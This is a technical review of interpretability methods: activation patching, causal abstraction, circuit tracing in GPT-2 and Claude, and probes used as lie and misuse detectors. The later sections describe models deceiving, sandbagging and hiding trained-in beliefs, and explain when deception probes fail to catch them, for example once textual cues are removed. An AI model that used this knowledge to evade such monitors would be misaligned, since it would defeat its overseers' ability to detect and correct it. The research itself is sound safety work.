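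In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They also say the examples moved the field forward.

An ignored component certainly doesn't make a direction spurious by itself. Suppose a network stores the same number twice, as $(x, x)$, and later computes $2h_1 - h_2$, which equals $x$. The direction $(1,1)$ is the right one to patch, and the output follows the source perfectly. But

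$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \frac35\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} + \frac15\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the later computation ignores the first of these parts, which makes up 90% of the direction's squared length. The useful question is whether the part that the model does read varies with the concept on real inputs. In this network, patching that part alone has the full effect. In the $(u, v)$ example, it has none. When nonlinear layers follow, the split into parts that are read and ignored is less clean, so the test is harder to interpret.

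### States the model never produces

No real sentence can produce the patched state $(0, 1)$, because $v$ is always 0. Combining parts of two real hidden states often creates such a state. Even a complete real state can be out of place, as *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) found when trying to make code models switch programming languages. The patches copied late-layer activations from, for example, the middle of a Rust function to a position just after a tag announcing Python. No ordinary input combines the two, and the model defaulted to its most confident generic continuation, which was Python. Patching succeeded in 2 of 45 settings and steering in 9 of 45, mostly at strengths that could damage the output. These failures are weak evidence that the copied activations don't represent the language.

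Unfamiliar states don't always cause trouble. When Othello-GPT's activations were edited to represent impossible boards, its output still followed the rules exactly, which general damage could hardly produce. The risk that general damage explains a result is greatest when the only measure is whether one answer becomes more likely than another. Balcells and colleagues used a stricter test for the sequences with known probabilities. They edited the model's decoded estimate of the hidden process, then checked whether later layers contained all the next-letter probabilities that the new estimate implied. The later layers did for most processes, as long as the edit came after roughly the first third of the layers.

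### Can an algorithm fit any network?

Causal abstraction extends this idea from one variable to an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to explain what it means for a system to implement a computation. Roughly, changing parts of the system must have the same effects as changing the matching variables in the algorithm.

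Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a network adds three numbers by first computing $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. The researcher runs the network on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, and a source input, 4 + 5 + 6, and replaces the part of the base's hidden state that supposedly holds $S$ with the same part of the source's. If the hypothesis is right, $S$ is now 9 and $c$ is still 3, so the network should answer 12, which is the correct answer to neither problem. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true. A high accuracy is much better evidence for the hypothesis than a changed answer, provided that the researcher found $S$ with a restricted method, such as a search for a linear subspace.

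Without that restriction, passing the test is weak evidence about how the network works. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm. The addition example suggests how. If every input has its own hidden state, the map can identify the input and look up the value of $S$. The edited description then combines $S = 9$ with all the other details of 1 + 2 + 3. No real input has that combination, so the map can translate it into any hidden state from which the network outputs 12. The network then passes the test even though the map did the addition.

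Nonlinear maps between activations and variables reached 100% interchange accuracy on a language model with random weights, even though such a model can't do the task, which is to choose the right name to complete a sentence. Powerful probes have the same problem because they can compute a property themselves, and intervening on the activations doesn't remove it. Restricting the maps to linear ones prevents this, but a real mechanism could be nonlinear, so using the restriction requires an assumption about how the network represents its variables.

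### Stating what an intervention assumes

In May 2026, *Position* argued that papers should disclose such assumptions whenever they make a causal claim. Its main complaint is that researchers report the size of an intervention's effect without explaining why that effect identifies the proposed mechanism. In the $(u, v)$ example, the effect travels through a normally dormant pathway. In probing with ablation, a null result could mean that the representation is too distributed for the edit to remove.

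The proposed remedy, taken from econometrics, is for researchers to say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. They should then list their assumptions, test at least one or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. One coder examined ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five did not distinguish a score, such as faithfulness or an ablation effect, from causal support.

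A wider check of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and other basic details, so it can't establish what the main texts contain. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed even some of their assumptions. Disclosure matters regardless of those counts, because every causal conclusion from an edit needs assumptions. For example, a claim that one direction carries grammatical number assumes that the part of the direction that affects later layers differs between real singular and plural sentences. Researchers can measure whether it does before patching any activations.

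## Tracing how a computation runs through the network

Once an experiment has shown that a model uses a piece of information, researchers try to find out which components compute it, which ones read it, and in what order they act. They look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce one behaviour. Experiments can test each connection separately, but it is much harder to establish that the circuit is complete, or that no other circuit fits the evidence equally well.

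### How GPT-2 picks the right name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 heads.

They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. It replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along a chosen route, such as the one from that head straight to the final scores. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls, the head matters through that route. The researchers then patched the routes leading into the heads they had just found, and repeated the process. The main steps, in the order the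 model performs them, are:

| Heads | Position | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | second "John" | detect that the name has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | copy that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | final "to" | attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |

The signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on is mainly the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself.

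To test whether the circuit is faithful, Wang and colleagues fixed every head outside it at its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56 in the full model, and the circuit alone kept 87% of it. But a faithful circuit can still be half of the story. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the answer. Each is perfectly faithful by itself. Completeness therefore requires the circuit $C$ and the whole model $M$ to respond alike when both lose the same heads $K$:

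$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. If $C$ is one of the two identical circuits and $K$ is all of it, nothing is left of $C$, but the model still works.

GPT-2 does have backup components of this kind. Knocking out all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, and the completeness gaps were then small for random sets and whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire preference. *Position* criticises the study for not stating whether the circuit covers every causal pathway, which is a little unfair, since the researchers tested for this and reported that the circuit fell short.

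A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but was clearly less complete. A worse explanation can therefore get a better faithfulness score. Both circuits leave the MLPs untouched, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

If the model detects the wrong name by its repetition, as the circuit implies, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. An extra sentence about Mary did raise the error rate, from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%.

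### Building an attribution graph

Finding those 26 heads took a long search by hand, and a single head can have many unrelated jobs. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that traces learned features instead, one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates a model's MLPs using sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

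$$a^{(l)} = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} h^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat y^{(l)} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(l' \to l)}\, a^{(l')}$$

Here $g$ sets activations below a threshold to zero, and $\hat y^{(l)}$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Replacing each MLP's output with its estimate gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's top token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

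To make the replacement model's output match the original's, the researchers add an error term at each layer and position, equal to whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce on that prompt. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee an exact match, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

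With those values fixed, the route between any two features is linear. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every direct route from what $s$ writes to what $t$ reads. The target's total input is the sum of these contributions. For illustration, suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 into a feature that promotes "Austin". It contributes 1.5. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 0.8 and the error terms 0.2, the total is 2.5, and "Texas" supplies 60% of it.

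Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute size of each connection and rescale the ones entering each node to add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along routes of every length is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers keep the nodes and connections that most influence the output, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand. The finished graph is a hypothesis, which they test by changing the features' contributions in the original model.

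### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. The two branches meet at features that promote "Austin". A shortcut around this two-step route also contributes to the answer.

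The effects of the interventions mostly matched the graph. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of this agreement comes from the design of the test. The intervention holds activations at their altered values over a range of layers, so direct effects inside that range have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues are therefore right to give most weight to the change in the model's answer.

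Attribution graphs can also show how a model gets an intermediate result, which the Jacobian lens doesn't show. For 36 + 59, one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit from 6 and 9, another estimates the size of the sum, and together they give 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so this account is still incomplete.

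### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successful cases, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The most serious omission from an attribution graph is what determines where attention heads attend. When a model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph traces the prediction back to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attended there because that "Sally" followed "Aunt". For the same reason, an attribution graph would miss the central step of the GPT-2 circuit, in which some heads change where others attend.

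Error terms leave another gap in the graphs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they miss cases where one feature matters because it keeps another inactive.

The replacement model may also reach the same activations as the original model by different steps. In the graph, one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, which is good enough to suggest experiments. But when the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged increasingly in the layers after that.

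In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that was already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that, for any starting year, promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and found several that promote later years.

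Some of these features hardly depended on the starting year. The one with the most influence on the answer "18" would promote 62 even if the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. The transcoder may have split one general comparison into many narrow rules. However, Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, and many such features together could add up to the right comparison. The replication supports using attribution graphs to find relevant parts of a model, but gives less support for interpreting each feature as a step in the model's computation.

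### How Claude counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) combines probing with circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. In one prompt, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42, so "tin" would fit but "aluminum" would not. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to count the characters, infer the width from earlier lines and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

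A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the model represents the count along more than one direction. The average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of the variation among them.

The curve matters because of how attention compares two numbers. Let $i$ be the current count and $k$ the line width. If each were a position along one direction, a head's dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$, which just keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line. On a circle, a head can rotate one number by a small offset $\varepsilon$ before comparing them:

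$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta(i+\varepsilon)\\ \sin\theta(i+\varepsilon)\end{pmatrix}\cdot\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta k\\ \sin\theta k\end{pmatrix} = \cos\theta(i+\varepsilon-k)$$

This is largest at $i = k - \varepsilon$, just before the line is full. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but its "boundary heads" do something very similar. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the heads apply their query and key matrices, the similarity is almost 1 where the count is slightly below the width. A single boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can. Near the end of the model, the space left and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

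Removing the six-dimensional subspace increased prediction error mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing its contents with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also disrupted the prediction of a line break by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line's length. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks sections in listings of code changes, and the insertion drew their attention away from the previous line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that drew more attention away tended to disrupt the prediction more.

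Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching alone, and made little progress. They were fitting probes to a single direction, hadn't separated the character count from the line width, and didn't expect the width to appear only at line breaks. They later used the learned features to work out what to probe for, which is a strong argument for combining the methods.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that zeroing an idealised helix for the count at layer 5 had little effect on line breaks at widths within the training range and a larger effect at widths outside that range. The idealised curve may leave out directions that the model uses, or other layers may supply the count.

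### The same steps in plain neurons

Arora and colleagues avoid the replacement model's error terms by tracing the model's own neurons. They applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude.

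They chose the neurons by their descriptions and already knew which groups to look for, so the match they call striking is weaker evidence than their interventions. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, usually in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of the 50 questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

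Using neurons doesn't explain how attention patterns form, because this method also holds those patterns fixed when it calculates influence. The connections aren't sparse either. A circuit for subject–verb agreement needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

### Can several circuits explain the same behaviour?

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

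One reason for the large number is that the same activations can stand for different logical operations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is true, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. The choice has to be consistent with the interpretations of the other neurons, but many combinations meet this requirement.

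Starting from an algorithm didn't yield a single explanation. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

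Some of these explanations are compatible because they describe redundant circuits. The researchers ran each circuit without the rest of the network, so two circuits could both pass because the network uses both, as in the example of the identical circuits. A completeness test would reject either one alone, but it would not show whether a neuron computes OR or AND. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that toy networks may exaggerate the problem, and that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a model.

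Work on language models suggests that the problem persists there. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports multiple valid circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. As the title suggests, circuits with different components may still carry out the same computation, which would make the differences much less worrying. But in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), reasonable changes to the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reserves the term "strong non-uniqueness" for equally faithful circuits that share few connections. This distinction is useful because two circuits that differ by one minor connection give nearly the same explanation.

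Sometimes what researchers treat as one behaviour is several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task, such as variants of the sentences about Mary and John. Each circuit worked on the other's version in only 43 of 136 pairs. Results also depend on the size of the units that make up a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples, but removing one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as on its own. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but shared few neurons from one example to the next.

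*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes this kind of ambiguity as a normal feature of reasoning from finite evidence and argues that only further assumptions can resolve it. How much it matters may depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons, so the choice of ablation alone can determine which circuit a researcher reports.

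## Probes as detectors of lies, harmful requests and other behaviour

A company that wants to catch requests for help with cyberattacks needs a score that is high for these requests and low for everything else, even on text unlike the examples used to build the detector. It doesn't need to know how its model represents the requests. Whether the model uses the information behind the score is a separate question, as it was when researchers used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections.

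*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong to distinguish detecting the truth from representing it. Someone who reverses every tip can forecast the market well from his advice alone, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he doesn't buy shares based on them. Similarly, a detector only needs a pattern of activations that carries information about what is true. To say that the pattern represents the truth, the paper adopts two further conditions: the model uses the pattern, and the pattern can be mistaken.

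How much the other conditions matter depends on what the detector is for. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one auditing tool among several, useful even if they detect something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that it believes it has a certain goal. Only the strong hope requires evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. But a signal that only correlates with lying can disappear when the topic, the prompt or the model changes, and tests on new data reveal this only for the changes somebody thought to test.

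### Looking for truth without labels

Most truth probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false, which is no help with questions people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), answers each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

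$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over all the pairs. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the lazy solution of answering 0.5 to everything. It also pushes the probe towards extremes, since answers of 0.6 and 0.4 cost 0.16 while 0.99 and 0.01 cost only 0.0001, so the outputs don't measure how confident the model is. Nothing in the formula says which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, which means that accuracy can't fall below 50%.

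Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted to remove any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This would be expected if CCS had found information in the model about which answer is correct, rather than about which answer the model will give. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

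Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS and an earlier supervised probing method on LLaMA 30B. The supervised probes, trained on statements about other topics, were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts but 37–41% accurate on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

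CCS reached only 50–57% accuracy, even though its loss was close to zero. In the last layer, it gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and those with one 0.035. A probe that detects only the word "not" would output 1 and 0 for every pair, which gives a loss of zero. Subtracting each group's average should have largely prevented this in a linear probe, but the reported results used a small neural network, which can still detect negation when the averages are equal. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against the original, linear method than it first appears.

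Their conceptual objection doesn't depend on that detail. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ of it,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

A probe for "true and widely believed" is as consistent as a probe for truth. The two differ only on truths that most people don't believe, which are the cases where an unsupervised method would be most valuable. Labels don't solve this, because people can label only what they can check, and a probe for "true and easy to check" would fit those labels perfectly.

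*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) compares CCS with two other unsupervised methods and suggests that its results come largely from the contrast pairs, so the consistency loss may matter little. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes, more hopefully, that the failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the probe. But it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, and a useful detector needs a far higher score. Interventions have since shown that some truth directions affect a model's answers, but this doesn't establish whether those directions separate truth from common belief.

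### Detecting the intention to deceive

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so a truth probe doesn't necessarily detect lies. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues trained a linear probe to detect the intention to deceive. They gave a model the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe's input ended before the words that make a claim such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" true or false.

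*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that these probes scored AUROCs above 0.96 at detecting concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The original study also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of whole responses. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

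Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most of a probe's alarms can be false when deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then among a million responses the corrected probe would catch 732 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,990 honest ones, so about 93% of its alarms would be false. This estimate assumes that honest responses resemble the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, but the probes often flag fiction and role-play as well.

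### Different lies need different probes

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, using ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. They also wrote 16 pairs of instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each. Some of the AUROCs were:

| Dataset | General probe | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
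| A game that rewards convincing lies | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The right-hand column overstates how well the probes work, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The best single probe they could choose in advance averaged 0.721. In a fairer test, with artificial datasets for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases.

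The score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, and one example suggests why. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about known software faults in the 737 MAX. The general probe flags the honest answer, perhaps because it conflicts with the role.

Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of training facts only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content, but this result does not establish that, because it would also follow if the probes detected the wording of an order to deceive. The two classes in the training data differ only in their instructions, so changing the instructions changes what the probe learns to separate, while changing the facts alters both classes equally.

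A probe can also fail on new kinds of deception even when the model's activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most. On the two datasets where the first probe scored lowest, a probe trained on role-play did almost as well as these when limited to around 15 of the 100 directions, but finding those directions required labelled examples of the new deception. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the sandbagging score rose only to 0.662.

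Role-play raises a further problem, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist can assert something false that its character sincerely believes. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters and found that many of the eight probes they tested became unreliable. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models also reliably mislead without saying anything false, and there is no obvious reason why a probe trained to recognise falsehoods would flag this.

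The clearest case of a probe detecting something other than deception involves models that falsely deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report that a benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies in Llama-3.3-70B, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Checking only whether the reply denied knowledge, without using any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916, because 125 of the 139 lies were such denials.

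They then compared only replies that consisted of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer", which was a lie in 78 cases and honest in 112. On Llama, directions taken from the model's role-play of honest and deceptive characters did no better than random ones. A direction for knowledge did better. They found it by putting the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, then taking the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. This direction separated the lies from the honest replies clearly on two of the four models, barely on a third, and not at all on the fourth. The lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so the comparison controls for wording but not topic. At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors tested identified half the lies on any model.

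### Models trained to lie

Most of these tests tell a model to lie, but safety researchers worry most about lies a model has learned to tell. Cooney and colleagues argue that many earlier models trained to "lie" may not have been lying, since a model trained to say the sky is green might come to believe it or produce the words by reflex. They therefore trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden belief that shows up in their written reasoning. One version believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

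Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, ordinary prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models. On the models trained to lie, the AUROC of the 2025 type of probe fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. So the probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated the two well.

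Training isn't the only cause of this probe's poor performance, since it also did badly when the researchers merely prompted a model to keep the user's gender secret. A new probe, which reads the hidden state as the model answers "did you lie in the last message?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted secret but only 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read those models' written reasoning reached 0.82. This comparison favours the language model, because the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far from achievable, though the weak one is still plausible.

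### Reading the words instead of the behaviour

A probe is most valuable when the text doesn't reveal what a model is doing, because otherwise a classifier that reads the text would be enough. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at ICML 2026, tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When probes relied on tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, removing those tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

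The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. The probes scored 0.58 for bias on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging probe was therefore useless on these models, and its original score was little evidence that it could detect hidden sandbagging. The hidden states may still contain the information, since a differently trained probe might find it.

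Probes for malicious requests have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no useful cues left would score about 0.5. This one ranked harmless requests above malicious ones almost every time, so the remaining cues must have been misleading. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* similarly found that probes said to detect a model's awareness of being tested responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks.

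### Reusing a probe on a successor model

Companies often replace their models, and retraining every probe takes time. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was a chat model, and the other was a distilled model, trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words alone don't show whether a request is harmful.

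The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. These findings are compatible because movement at right angles to a linear probe's weights doesn't change its output. Under a simple model of the data, a 30-degree rotation would preserve 87% of the separation between the classes. The probes kept 88–98% of it on the distilled models. In a comparison modelled on control tasks, directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

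A probe that still works after the model is changed may be detecting something other than harmfulness. On XSTest, the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, while a classifier given only the text scored 0.728. On prompts from another source, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of everyday instructions, but they also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. On the distilled models, the share of these harmless prompts flagged rose to 38–68%.

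The thresholds didn't carry over to new prompts either. One that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in the other set. The direction needs little adjustment between these models, but users would have to reset the threshold for each new source of text.

### Screening prompts for Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into the public versions of its Gemini models to help detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research, which used prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds little computation because it uses hidden states that the model has to compute anyway. Running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking another language model to judge the prompt.

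Earlier designs failed on long inputs. A standard linear probe scores every token and takes the average. If a 100-token request for an attack sits among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, it makes up about 0.01% of that average. An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but the weights must add up to one over the whole prompt. Even if each token of the request got 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request would account for only 1.6% of the total.

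Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem and creates another. With 900,000 tokens, there are 900,000 chances for harmless text to produce one high score by accident. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest result:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

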